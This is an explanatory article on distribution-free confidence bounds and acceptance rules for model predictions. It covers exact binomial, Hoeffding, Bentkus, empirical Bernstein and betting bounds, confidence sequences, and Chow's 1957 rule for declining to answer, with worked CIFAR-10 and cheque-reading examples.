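# Distribution-free confidence intervals and their use in deciding when to trust model predictions

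## What a distribution-free guarantee says, and what it means to accept a prediction

A distribution-free confidence interval is a range of values, calculated from a sample, that will contain an unknown feature of the population with a chosen probability, whatever the distribution of the data. Statisticians have had such intervals for error rates since the 1930s. People who run machine-learning models now use them to decide which outputs to act on without checking and which to pass to a person or a slower system.

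Suppose a classifier sorts small photographs into ten classes, such as cat, dog and automobile, and gets about 93% of them right. Its operator wants to use the labels unchecked but can tolerate errors in at most 5% of those used, so the operator cannot accept every label. The operator also has a few hundred correctly labelled photographs that were not used in training. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) tests this case on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny images, using the same classifier with different numbers of labelled images. With 250 labelled images, the least restrictive rule that met the 5% limit at 95% confidence accepted the classifier's labels for 70.84% of 10,000 new test images. This rose to 80.56% with 500 labelled images and 84.82% with 1,000, where 2.05% of the accepted labels were wrong.

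The same decision arises wherever software acts on a prediction. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists an AI agent that either executes a call to an outside tool or defers to a human, a moderation system that may block a comment automatically, and a clinical model that either commits to a diagnosis or passes the case on.

### The parts of an acceptance rule

The population here is every photograph the classifier might be given in use, together with its true label. A population quantity is a fixed number that describes all of those cases, such as the classifier's true error rate. Nobody can observe it directly. An operator sees only a sample, a finite batch of cases, and the error rate in the batch will differ somewhat from the true one. Gogulapati's test found 708 errors in 10,000 images, or 7.08%; another 10,000 would have given a slightly different count. A calibration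 set is a sample of labelled cases not used in training, from which the operator computes a bound or a threshold. Training images are unsuitable because a network can fit them almost perfectly and still err on new ones.

Drawing conclusions about a population from a sample requires an assumption about how the cases were collected. The usual assumption is that they are independent draws from one distribution, which means that every case comes from the same source and knowing one gives no hint about the next. Exchangeability is a weaker condition, which requires only that the joint distribution of the cases stays the same when they are reordered. Independent draws from one distribution always satisfy it. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives another example, cases picked at random from a finite pool without replacement, which are exchangeable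 but not independent because each pick changes what is left. Exchangeability is enough for the prediction sets described below, but the guarantees for acceptance rules mostly assume independent draws.

Every prediction also needs a score, a number the system uses to rank its outputs from most to least trusted. A neural network classifier usually ends in a softmax layer, which turns its raw outputs into positive numbers that add up to one, with one number per class. The largest of these can serve as the score. Gogulapati's figures above instead use the entropy of these numbers, which is low when one class has nearly all the weight. An acceptance rule compares the score with a threshold and accepts the prediction if the score passes. Otherwise, it declines the prediction or refers the case to someone else.

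The guarantee holds even if the score is bad. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, assume nothing about the score and use only how it ranks the cases. But with a bad score, the system accepts fewer cases. Gogulapati ranked predictions by how far an image's internal representation lay from the typical one for its class. With this score, 250 calibration images were too few to justify any threshold at the 5% limit, so the system declined everything.

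Selective error is the error rate among accepted predictions, and the acceptance rate is the share of all cases that the rule accepts. (Many papers call these "selective risk" and "coverage", though coverage has a different meaning for prediction sets.) As a formula:

selective error = P(accepted and wrong) / P(accepted)

In the run with 1,000 calibration images, the classifier got 174 of the 8,482 accepted test images wrong. The whole test set had 10,000 images, so accepted errors made up 1.74% of all images and 2.05% of accepted images. The classifier's other 534 errors were among the 1,518 declined images. It got more than a third of the declined images wrong, and someone has to deal with them.

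Selective error, the number of accepted errors divided by the number of accepted cases, is hard to control because both numbers change with the threshold. Suppose a rule accepts 100 cases, 3 of them wrong. If a stricter threshold drops 40 correct cases and none of the wrong ones, 3 errors remain in 60 cases, and selective error rises from 3% to 5%. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) identifies the random denominator as the reason selective error is harder to handle than an ordinary error rate. If the rule accepts no cases, selective error is undefined, not zero.

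A limit on selective error also does not guarantee a minimum acceptance rate. A rule that accepts only one case in a thousand can satisfy the limit and still be useless. According to the review in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), designers of earlier methods maximise or report the acceptance rate but do not guarantee it jointly with selective error.

### Alpha and delta

An operator who wants a guarantee has to choose two numbers. Alpha, the target, is the highest selective error the operator will allow. Delta, the failure probability, is the allowed chance that an unlucky calibration set leads to a rule that breaks alpha. Geifman and El-Yaniv write the requirement, in effect, as

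P(selective error of the chosen rule > alpha) < delta

where the probability runs over the random draw of the labelled sample. A certificate is a threshold that comes with this statement attached.

If 1,000 operators with the same classifier each collect a separate calibration set and run the same procedure with alpha and delta both at 5%, on average no more than 50 of them will get a rule whose true selective error is above 5%. Those operators will have a bad rule until they recalibrate, even though their calibration data looked fine. For everyone else, up to one accepted prediction in twenty may still be wrong, which the guarantee allows. Delta applies to the draw of the calibration set and not to individual photographs, so once the set is collected, whether the rule's true error is within alpha is already settled.

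Alpha and delta are separate choices. Geifman and El-Yaniv set delta at 0.001, far stricter than Gogulapati's 0.05. With about 5,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and alpha at 1%, their rule accepted 78.56% of a separate test set, and 0.92% of the accepted predictions were wrong.

A certificate is justified by an upper confidence bound on selective error, which Gogulapati computes with the exact binomial method of 1934. On the 1,000 calibration images, the chosen rule accepted 846 predictions, of which 15 were wrong. That is an error rate of under 1.8%, but the bound is 4.03% because it allows for sampling error in a small sample and because the bounds had to cover 315 candidate rules at once. The rule qualifies because 4.03% is below the 5% target. The 2.05% error rate on the test images can't justify the certificate, because it was measured later on one finite sample and could have fallen on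 either side of the target.

The stated delta is valid only if the operator makes certain choices before drawing the calibration sample. Priye and colleagues list the score, the division of cases into groups that each get a guarantee, the order in which the procedure tries thresholds, and the distribution that the calibration cases come from. An operator who tries ten scores on the calibration set and keeps the one that looks best is likely to keep one that did well partly by chance. The stated delta then no longer applies unless the procedure accounts for that search.

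Some methods offer a weaker guarantee. *LEC* (2025) keeps the chance of error among accepted predictions at or below alpha on average over both the calibration set and the new case. An average of 5% could mean that half of all calibration sets give an error rate of 2% and the other half 8%, if their rules accept equally many cases. That may be acceptable to someone who recalibrates every week, but someone who calibrates once and uses the rule for a year gets only one of those error rates, and needs the guarantee with both alpha and delta.

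### An interval, a set and a stated probability

A figure such as 95% can belong to three quite different statements about the same classifier, and readers often take one for another.

A confidence interval bounds a population quantity, sometimes on one side only, as in "the true selective error is at most 4.03%." The statistician Jerzy Neyman, who introduced confidence intervals in 1937, treats the unknown quantity as a constant and the ends of the interval as random, because they depend on the sample. The probability describes how often the procedure succeeds, so someone who keeps computing 99% intervals, for one problem or for many different ones, will be right about 99% of the time. It does not apply to a single finished calculation. If the computed limits are 1 and 2, Neyman's answer to whether the true value lies between them with 99% probability is "obviously in the negative," because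 the value is a constant that either lies between 1 and 2 or does not.

A prediction set lists possible answers for one new case, so for a blurry photograph it might contain "cat" and "dog". *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) describes a procedure that uses around 500 calibration images to produce sets that contain the right label with probability at least 90%, or whatever level the user picks. This probability is called coverage. More labels shrink a confidence interval for the error rate towards a point, but they don't shrink a prediction set in the same way, because a photograph that could be either a cat or a dog stays ambiguous however large the calibration set is.

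Coverage is also an average, taken over calibration sets and new cases together. Shafer and Vovk (2007), in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*, show that when there are only two possible labels, a valid 95% method can return both, which guarantees that the true label is included, or neither, which guarantees that it is missed. One could safely offer odds of 19 to 1 on the method before seeing any data, but not after seeing that it had returned an empty set.

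With few calibration cases, coverage can also vary widely from one calibration set to another, even when the average is on target. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, calibrated a classifier of colon tissue on sets of only 10 images, aiming for 90% coverage. Average coverage met the target, but 19% of the calibration sets gave coverage below 85%. The 90% describes all cases together, so an operator cannot assume it holds for the cases whose prediction set contains a single label, though these are tempting to accept. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, found applied papers that present prediction sets as "personalized" measures of uncertainty, a mistake they compare to the familiar misreading of confidence intervals.

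Of these figures, only the model's own probability is specific to this photograph, and it comes with no guarantee. If the softmax output for "cat" is 0.98, the softmax calculation does not ensure that 98% of such predictions are correct. Hullman and colleagues call these outputs pseudo-probabilities. A model is "calibrated" if its probabilities do match the frequencies, so that nine in ten of its predictions at 0.9 are correct. This meaning is different from the one in "calibration set".

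Gogulapati's classifier was not calibrated. On 1,000 held-out images, its top softmax output averaged 0.981 and its accuracy was 92.4%. An operator who read the outputs as probabilities of being correct would have expected about 19 mistakes, but the classifier made 76. The outputs still worked well as a score, because an acceptance rule only requires doubtful cases to score lower than safe ones.

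### What "distribution-free" removes and what it keeps

Neyman's 1937 method assumes that the statistician knows the form of the distribution and lacks only the values of some of its parameters. R. A. Fisher's 1935 prediction interval, which Shafer and Vovk work through, requires normally distributed data. Nobody could credibly specify such a form for photographs or patients' records, and distribution-free methods don't require one. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that, for prediction sets, the distribution need not be smooth or belong to any known family, the model may fit the data badly, and the guarantee holds at the user's actual sample size, not only in the limit of a very large one.

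The guarantee for an acceptance rule needs few assumptions because each accepted prediction is either right or wrong. Whatever the distribution of the photographs, the probability of a given number of errors among a fixed number of independent accepted cases depends on only one unknown, the selective error. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, but the procedure then accepts fewer predictions, or none.

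The remaining condition is that the calibration cases must come from the same source, and be sampled in the same way, as the cases in use. If the operator calibrates on photographs taken by day and then runs the classifier at night, the arithmetic behind the certificate is still correct, but the certificate applies only to daytime photographs. This problem is called distribution shift, and the methods that correct for it need further assumptions. Even without shift, the guarantee holds only for the population as a whole. Priye and colleagues warn that a rule that is safe on average may be unsafe for a particular tool or group of patients, and certifying each group separately takes more labels.

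The sampling condition is also hard to check. Gogulapati drew the calibration images from CIFAR-10's official training pool and the test images from its official test set. The two are supposed to follow the same distribution, but Gogulapati concedes that the experiments cannot verify this.

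## Bounds on an error rate or a mean from a finite sample, 1934 to 2024

Suppose an operator fixes an acceptance rule in advance and runs it on a calibration set, where it accepts 200 predictions, 6 of them wrong. The observed selective error is 3%, but the true rate could be higher. If the calibration cases are independent draws from the population on which the operator will use the rule, several methods give an upper limit that has at most a 5% chance of falling below the true rate. The exact binomial method of 1934 gives 5.8%, and Hoeffding's inequality of 1963 gives 11.7%. Hoeffding's limit is higher because it also holds for outcomes that are not simply right or wrong, and much of the later work has gone into narrowing that gap.

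### The exact binomial limit

When each case is either right or wrong, the number of errors among n independent cases follows a binomial distribution, written Bin(n, p), in which the true error rate p is the only unknown. The operator can then try candidate values of p. If the true rate were 5%, a sample of 200 would contain 6 or fewer errors 12.4% of the time, so the operator's result would not be unusual. If the true rate were 7%, 6 or fewer errors would occur only 1.2% of the time. The probability of 6 or fewer errors is 5% when the true rate is about 5.8%, which is the upper limit.

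Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, worked out the method for any number of cases. With k errors in n cases, the upper limit U is the solution of

P(Bin(n, U) ≤ k) = delta

unless every case is an error, when U is 1. Statisticians call this inverting a test. Each candidate rate is a hypothesis, the binomial probability tests it, and the interval consists of the rates that survive. Clopper and Pearson wanted limits on both sides, so they also found a lower limit from the opposite tail. They printed charts from which readers could take the limits or plan the size of a sample. For a certificate only the upper limit matters, and all of delta can go to it.

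The limit falls below the true error rate p with probability at most delta. It does so only when the number of errors k in the sample of n cases is so small that P(Bin(n, p) ≤ k) is less than delta. Let k* be the largest count for which this holds. The limit then fails only if the sample contains k* errors or fewer, which by the choice of k* has probability less than delta. The proof uses no approximation, so it holds for 20 cases as well as for 20,000.

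An operator with a fixed target alpha can check whether U is at most alpha without solving for U, because this holds exactly when P(Bin(n, alpha) ≤ k) is at most delta. Priye and colleagues use this test. With 6 errors in 200 and a 5% target, the probability is 12.4%, so the operator cannot issue a certificate. A procedure that tests many thresholds on the same data also needs a safeguard, such as using a smaller delta for each test, or testing in an order fixed in advance and stopping at the first failure.

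If the sample has no errors, the equation becomes (1 − U)^n = delta, and the limit is

U = 1 − delta^(1/n)

For 200 error-free cases and a delta of 5%, the upper bound on the error rate is 1.5%. At this delta, the bound is approximately 3/n, where n is the number of cases. To certify a 5% target with no errors, the operator needs 0.95^n to be at most 0.05. This takes 59 cases, since 0.95^58 is 0.0510 and 0.95^59 is 0.0485. No method can certify the target with 58, because a system with a true error rate just above 5% makes no errors in 58 cases about 5.1% of the time. A method that issued a certificate on that record would wrongly certify such a system more often than the 5% delta allows.

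### Whether exact limits are too wide

Errors come in whole numbers, so the exact limit usually fails less often than delta allows. For example, with delta at 5%, a true rate of 5% and samples of 200, the limit falls below the true rate only if the sample has 4 errors or fewer, which happens 2.6% of the time. If 5 errors were also enough, the failure probability would be 6.2%, which exceeds delta. The operator therefore gets a wider limit than a 5% risk of failure would require. When the true rate is below about 1.5%, the limit cannot fail, since even a sample with no errors gives a limit of 1.5%. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) cites Neyman's work of 1935 for the general point that exact intervals on counts are not tight.

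Critics have long considered the extra width of exact intervals wasteful. Alan Agresti and Brent Coull titled their 1998 paper "Approximate Is Better than 'Exact' for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions". An approximate interval can have coverage close to 95% on average over the possible true rates, though its coverage is lower at some of them. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) describes the drawback of exact intervals as either greater length or the larger sample needed to keep the same expected length.

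How high the price is depends on the alternative. For 6 errors in 200, the approximation that E. B. Wilson published in 1927 gives an upper limit of 5.7%, barely below the exact 5.8%. The usual textbook formula, which replaces the binomial distribution with a normal one, gives

0.03 + 1.645 × √(0.03 × 0.97 / 200) = 0.0498

This would certify the 5% target. But a system with a true rate just above 5% produces 6 errors or fewer about 12.4% of the time, so an operator relying on the formula would run more than twice the stated risk. After a sample with no errors, the formula gives an upper limit of zero. Wilson's method does better, but its risk also sometimes exceeds the stated level. It would certify the 5% target after 52 error-free cases, which a system with a 5% error rate produces 6.9% of the time.

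Defenders of exact limits reply that coverage never drops below the stated level, whatever the true rate. According to *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, some regulators require exact intervals for this reason. The paper adds that the binomial distribution often describes the data accurately, whereas distributions fitted to continuous measurements are usually approximations. For certificates, the defenders have the better case, because an operator has one system with one unknown error rate. Good average coverage over other rates doesn't help if the approximate interval's coverage is below the stated level at that rate.

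### Hoeffding's inequality

Model outputs are often partly right. A reviewer might grade a summary by the share of its statements that are false, or software's reading of a scan by the share of tumour pixels it missed. Each case then has a loss between 0 and 1, and the operator wants to bound the mean loss in the population. The binomial argument no longer works, because many distributions of loss have the same mean.

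Wassily Hoeffding's inequality of 1963 covers all of them. For n independent losses between 0 and 1, and any t above zero,

P(true mean − sample mean ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2nt²)

where exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Setting the right-hand side equal to delta and solving for t gives the upper limit, with ln for the natural logarithm:

sample mean + √( ln(1/delta) / (2n) )

For a sample mean of 0.03, 200 cases and a delta of 5%, the margin is 0.0865 and the upper limit is 0.117. The margin grows in proportion to the range of the losses, so a loss that runs from 0 to 10 has a margin ten times as wide as one that runs from 0 to 1. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives the general form, in which each variable has its own lower and upper end and the squares of the ranges appear in the exponent.

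The proof starts from Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can be much larger than its average. If the average is A, the quantity reaches c or more with probability at most A/c. Hoeffding's argument applies this to an exponential:

1. For each case, take the true mean minus the observed loss, and add these differences up. The sample mean is too low by t or more exactly when the sum is at least nt.
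2. Pick a positive number λ, multiply the sum by it and take the exponential. The event in step 1 now means that the exponential is at least exp(λnt). By Markov's inequality, the probability of this is at most the average of the exponential divided by exp(λnt).
3. The exponential of a sum is a product with one factor per case. Because the cases are independent, the average of the product is the product of the averages.
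4. Hoeffding proved that each of these averages is at most exp(λ²/8), whatever the distribution of the loss between 0 and 1.
5. The probability is therefore at most exp(nλ²/8 − λnt). This is smallest at λ = 4t, where it equals exp(−2nt²).

The bound is loose mainly because of step 4. The 8 comes from the largest possible variance of a loss between 0 and 1, which is 0.25, the variance of a fair coin. Errors that occur 3% of the time have a variance of only 0.029. The simple inequality therefore gives a system with few errors the same margin as one that is wrong half the time. Even with no errors, the operator would need 600 cases to certify a 5% target, compared with 59 using the exact limit. Hoeffding's paper also contains a sharper bound that takes the mean into account. For a sample mean of 0.03 in 200 cases, it gives a limit of 6.9%.

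### Whole distributions and quantiles

An operator may want to know how the acceptance rate changes with the threshold, which means bounding the share of cases below every possible score at once. This share, as a function of the score, is the distribution function. Aryeh Dvoretzky, Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1956 that the sample version stays close to the true one everywhere:

P(largest gap between the two > ε) ≤ C exp(−2nε²)

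Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz left the constant C in their inequality unspecified. Pascal Massart proved in 1990 that C = 2 is enough and that no smaller constant works, as Birnbaum and McCarty had conjectured.

With 200 cases and a delta of 5%, ε is 0.096. If 80% of the sample scores lie below some threshold, the true share is between 70.4% and 89.6%, and the same margin applies at every other threshold simultaneously. An operator who needs only one side of the band gets a margin of 0.0865. Hoeffding's inequality gives the same margin for a single threshold chosen in advance, so covering all thresholds does not widen the margin. But the band is equally wide everywhere, and for shares near 0 or 1 the exact binomial limit at a single threshold is much tighter.

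The band also bounds quantiles, such as the median or the 95th percentile. Bounding a quantile requires no limit on how large the outcomes can be, because only their order matters. Suppose an operator times 59 responses. The chance that all 59 fall below the population's 95th percentile is at most 0.95^59, or about 4.8%, so the slowest is at or above that percentile with probability of at least 95%. The calculation is the same as for 59 error-free cases. Statisticians in the 1940s developed the idea into tolerance regions, which contain a chosen share of the population.

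### Why some means have no bound

Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved that no useful distribution-free interval exists for the mean of a quantity with no known upper limit, such as the cost of an error in dollars.

Suppose that 200 calibration cases each cost between $0 and $1, but one case in 100,000 in the population costs $10 million. That rare case adds $100 to the true mean, but a sample of 200 misses it 99.8% of the time. When that happens, the operator can't tell from the 200 observed costs whether the population includes such a case. If the rare case cost $10 billion instead, it would add $100,000 to the mean, and the sample would still miss it 99.8% of the time. A larger sample doesn't solve the problem, because for any sample size, an event can be rare enough that the sample will probably miss it and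 costly enough to dominate the mean.

*Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (Chen, 2023) states the theorem for any set of distributions in which each has a finite mean, every real number is the mean of at least one, and every mixture of two is also in the set. Suppose a procedure's interval contains the true mean with probability at least 95% for every distribution in the set. Then, whichever of them the data come from, the interval must also contain any other given number with probability at least 95%, which makes it nearly always useless. If the interval always has a finite lower end for even one of the distributions, its guaranteed coverage over the whole set is zero. These results hold even if the statistician decides when to stop sampling as the data arrive, or adds randomness to the procedure. Chen notes that the same reasoning rules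 out bounds on the variance and on the gap between the mean and the median.

Given independent draws, and without assuming the form of the distribution, an operator can therefore bound:

- a proportion, such as selective error or the acceptance rate;
- a quantile;
- a whole distribution function;
- the mean of an outcome whose smallest and largest possible values are known.

An operator who cares about dollar costs can cap them, for instance by counting every cost above $1,000 as $1,000. The mean of the capped costs has a valid bound, but that bound leaves out the part of a rare disaster's cost that exceeds the cap.

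### Tighter bounds for graded losses

Hoeffding's simple inequality uses only the sample mean, the range and the number of cases, so it ignores how much the losses vary. Suppose a reviewer grades 200 summaries by the share of their statements that are false. In 60 summaries a tenth of the statements are false, and in the other 140 none are. The mean loss is 3%, the same as for 6 outright errors in 200, so Hoeffding's limit is again 11.7%. But the variance of these losses is only 0.002, compared with 0.029 for the outright errors, so a tighter limit on their mean should be possible.

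One improvement is to go back to the binomial distribution. Bentkus (2004), in *On Hoeffding's inequalities*, showed that a sum of independent losses between 0 and 1 is at most e times as likely to reach a given whole number as a binomial count with the same mean. The same holds for unusually low sums, which are the ones that matter for an upper limit. An operator can therefore use the exact binomial calculation on graded losses after multiplying the probability by e:

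e × P(Bin(n, U) ≤ total loss) = delta

The total loss in both examples is 6, and the limit is 6.7%. Bentkus also explains why earlier refinements had stalled. Hoeffding's sharper bound is already the best possible among bounds in product form, so any improvement had to take a different form.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022), a method for choosing thresholds, computes the probability from both Hoeffding's sharper bound and Bentkus's bound and uses the smaller result. This result is valid because both are upper bounds on the same probability. The combination gives 6.7% here, only modestly higher than the 5.8% from the exact limit, and it allows partial losses. But it still depends only on the total loss, so it is the same for the 60 small losses as for the 6 large ones, even though the small losses vary less.

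Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, improved the constants in a type of bound that does give this credit. Sergei Bernstein's older inequality is tighter when the variance is small, but the user has to know a limit on the variance. An empirical Bernstein bound estimates the variance from the sample and adds a term to cover the error in the estimate. With V for the sample variance, the upper limit is

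sample mean + √( 2V ln(2/delta) / n ) + 7 ln(2/delta) / (3(n − 1))

For the 60 small losses, the variance term is 0.009 and the last term is 0.043, giving a limit of 8.2%, which is better than Hoeffding's 11.7% but worse than Bentkus's 6.7%. The last term shrinks in proportion to 1/n, faster than the variance term, so the bound improves with more data. With 2,000 summaries and the same mix of losses, the limit is 3.7%, slightly below Bentkus's 3.9%.

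Results on real tasks also depend on the type of loss. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* applies an empirical Bernstein bound to selective error, the average loss on accepted cases. It gives each accepted case a value equal to its loss minus the target, alpha, and each rejected case a value of zero. The mean of these values is at or below zero exactly when selective error meets the target, so the method can work with a bounded mean instead of a ratio. On COCO, a collection of photographs with a label for every pixel, it certified acceptance rates 22 percentage points higher than those from a method built on Hoeffding's inequality. On ADE20K, a similar collection, the Hoeffding method did better with a loss of either 0 or 1.

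### Bounds from betting

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas build tighter intervals from a gambling argument in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020, published in a journal in 2024). To find an upper limit, the statistician takes a candidate mean m and bets that losses will be lower than m.

1. The statistician starts with one unit of money.
2. Before each case, the statistician chooses a stake λ between 0 and 1/(1 − m). The choice may depend on earlier cases but not on the coming one.
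3. The case reveals a loss X, and the money is multiplied by 1 + λ(m − X). It grows if the loss is below m and shrinks if the loss is above m, but it never becomes negative.
4. If the true mean is m or higher, this multiplier averages at most 1. However cleverly the statistician chooses the stakes, the money cannot grow on average.
5. The mathematician Jean Ville proved in the 1930s that money with these properties has a probability of at most delta of ever reaching 1/delta. For a delta of 5%, that is 20 times the starting sum.
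6. If the money does reach 1/delta, the statistician rejects m. The interval consists of every candidate that survives its own game.

In the example of 6 errors in 200 predictions, suppose the statistician keeps the stake at 0.5 throughout. Against a candidate rate of 10%, each correct prediction multiplies the money by 1.05 and each error multiplies it by 0.55. The final amount is 1.05^194 × 0.55^6, or about 357, so the statistician rejects 10%. Against 7%, the final amount is about 18.6, just short of the 20 needed to reject it. The lowest rate the statistician can reject is about 7.1%.

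The best stake depends on the data. At the maximum stake against a candidate of 5%, each correct prediction multiplies the money by 1/0.95, so the money reaches 20 after 59 correct predictions, the same number as with the exact limit. But a single error loses all of it. For the summaries with 60 small losses, a large stake is much safer because no single case can lose much of the money. The table compares all the bounds at a delta of 5%. Each betting row uses one stake for the whole game.

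| Upper limit on the mean loss, 200 cases | 6 losses of 1 | 60 losses of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial limit | 5.8% | does not apply |
| Hoeffding, simple form | 11.7% | 11.7% |
| Hoeffding, sharper form | 6.9% | 6.9% |
| Bentkus | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Empirical Bernstein | 10.6% | 8.2% |
| Betting, stake 0.5 | 7.1% | 6.1% |
| Betting, stake 1 | 9.3% | 4.6% |

The stakes may depend only on earlier cases, so the operator cannot pick the better of the two betting rows after seeing the results. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas instead estimate the variance from the cases so far and bet more when it is small, up to a cap of a half or three quarters of the maximum stake. For a two-sided interval, they split the money between bets that the mean is higher than m and bets that it is lower. In their simulations, the resulting intervals were about as wide as the older ones when the data were fair coin tosses,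 and much narrower when the losses were lopsided and had low variance, as a good model's losses usually are.

The betting view also explains why the older bounds are loose. In the game that corresponds to Hoeffding's inequality, the average multiplier is usually below 1 even when the candidate mean is correct, so the statistician bets at unfair odds and takes longer to reach 20. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) likewise treats the Hoeffding and Bernstein intervals as special cases of betting. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas prove that every fair game against a candidate mean has the form in step 3 for some choice of stakes, so the remaining problem is to choose the stakes well.

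Betting intervals are less convenient to compute because they have no simple formula. Software has to run the betting game for each candidate mean on a fine grid. When the stakes adapt, the result also depends on the order of the cases. For a fixed batch of independent cases, the final sums can be averaged over many random orderings, but this has been found neither to help nor to hurt.

### Checking after every new case

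Labels often arrive one at a time, and an operator may want to stop collecting them as soon as the upper limit on the error rate is low enough. The exact binomial limit does not allow this, because its guarantee holds only for a number of cases fixed in advance. Each time the operator checks the limit again, a bad system has another chance to pass.

Suppose the true error rate is just above 5% and the operator recalculates the exact limit after every case, stopping once it is at or below 5%. The system can first pass after 59 cases, if it has made no errors, which happens 4.8% of the time. It can next pass after 93 cases with one error. Another 2.6% of samples pass then, because they have one error in the first 59 cases and none in the next 34. The chance of wrongly passing the system is already about 7.5% after these two opportunities, and a third comes at 124 cases with two errors.

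The remedy is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that are all correct together with probability at least 1 − delta. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary intervals, for which the probability applies to each sample size separately. With a confidence sequence, the operator can stop sampling at any time, for any reason that depends on the data so far, and the latest interval is still valid.

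Herbert Robbins and colleagues developed confidence sequences in the 1960s and 1970s. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) extended them to many problems without assuming a particular form for the distribution. The betting method already produces confidence sequences, because Ville's result limits the chance that the money *ever* reaches 1/delta. In the running example, the 7.1% limit from a stake of 0.5 would still have been valid if the operator had checked after each of the 200 cases. The operator may also keep the lowest limit seen so far.

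This freedom makes the limit looser. After 200 cases it is 7.1%, while the exact limit for a single look is 5.8%. With a stake of 0.5, the operator needs 122 error-free cases to certify a 5% target instead of 59. A larger stake would reduce that number, but the operator would lose more with each error. If the stake stayed the same for ever, the limit would settle somewhat above the true rate however many cases came in. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas let the stake shrink as cases accumulate, roughly in proportion to 1/√(t ln t) after t cases.

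As the sample size n grows, the best confidence sequences narrow almost as fast as ordinary intervals, in proportion to √(ln ln n / n) rather than 1/√n. The extra factor, √(ln ln n), grows so slowly that Waudby-Smith and Ramdas treat it as a constant. Even for 10^80 cases, about the number of atoms in the observable universe, ln ln n is only 5.2.

The betting argument also doesn't require independence, only that each new case has the same expected loss given all the earlier cases, even if the rest of the distribution changes. An operator can therefore use it on a stream of related cases, as long as the expected loss stays constant. If the system's error rate rises after the first thousand cases, the early winnings still count towards rejecting a candidate rate that is now too low.

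## Rules for declining to answer, 1957 to 2010

The bounds described so far let an operator judge a given acceptance rule, but they do not determine which cases the rule should decline. Engineers took up that question in the 1950s for machines that read magnetic-ink numbers on bank cheques. C. K. Chow worked out the best rule in 1957 at the Burroughs Corporation and analysed it further in 1970. *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), a collection edited by Ashok Agrawala, reprints both papers.

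### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a correct answer costs nothing, and declining costs d. Suppose also that the machine knows the probability of each possible character, given the signal it has just read. If the largest of these probabilities is p, answering with that character costs 1 − p on average, and declining costs d. The machine should therefore answer only when

largest probability ≥ 1 − d

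For example, if a misread digit costs the bank $10 and a clerk's check costs $2, then d is 0.2 and the machine should answer when the most likely digit has a probability of 0.8 or above. If a digit is a 7 with probability 0.9, answering costs $1 on average, so the machine answers. If the probability is 0.7, answering costs $3 on average, so the machine passes the cheque to the clerk. No other rule can have a lower average cost, because this one takes the cheaper option in every case.

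If correct answers also carry a loss, that loss is subtracted from both the loss for declining and the loss for an error, and d becomes the first difference divided by the second. With only two possible answers, the larger probability is always at least 0.5, so a machine with d at 0.5 or more never declines.

### How error falls as the system declines more

In an example with 1,000 cases, the largest probability is 0.99 for 500 cases, 0.95 for 200, 0.90 for 150, 0.70 for 100 and 0.50 for 50. The table shows the average results when the system declines the least certain groups first, with d set to 0.2 and each error counted as a loss of 1.

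| Declined | Accepted | Errors among accepted | Selective error | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 85 | 8.5% | 85 |
| 50 | 950 | 60 | 6.3% | 70 |
| 150 | 850 | 30 | 3.5% | 60 |
| 300 | 700 | 15 | 2.1% | 75 |
| 500 | 500 | 5 | 1.0% | 105 |

The penalty is lowest when the system declines the 150 cases below 0.8, as the rule requires. Chow also proved that no other rule makes fewer errors while declining the same share of cases. If the system instead accepted a case at 0.70 and declined one at 0.90, it would make 0.2 more errors on average while declining the same number of cases.

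Each additional case declined tends to remove fewer errors. Declining the first 50 cases removes 25 errors, or one for every two cases, while declining the last 200 removes only 10, or one for every twenty. Chow showed in 1970 that this pattern holds in general. On a smooth curve of errors against cases declined, the slope at any point is −d, so a system with d at 0.2 stops declining cases at the point where one more would remove 0.2 errors.

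Selective error can never exceed d under this rule, because no accepted case has a chance of error above d. It is usually much lower than d, and in the table it is 3.5% when d is 20%.

Even with the true probabilities, some errors remain among the accepted cases. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare real systems with a perfect score, which ranks every correct prediction above every wrong one. In the example, a perfect score would let the system accept 915 cases without error. Chow's rule cannot match this because identical signals sometimes have different correct answers. Rabanser and Papernot count this ambiguity as one of five sources of the shortfall. The others are a model too simple for the task, a score that ranks cases badly, small samples, and a remainder that includes distribution shift.

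### Probabilities and costs that nobody knows

Chow's rule assumes that the true probabilities are known. In an example from the 1970 paper, two classes are equally common and the machine takes a single measurement. Measurements are spread evenly from 0 to 1 for the first class and from 0.5 to 2.5 for the second. A measurement between 0.5 and 1 could come from either class, but is twice as likely to come from the first, so the more likely class has a probability of 2/3. If d is above 1/3, the machine answers every time and gets an eighth of all cases wrong. If d is below 1/3, it declines every case in the overlap, which is three eighths of the total, and makes no errors.

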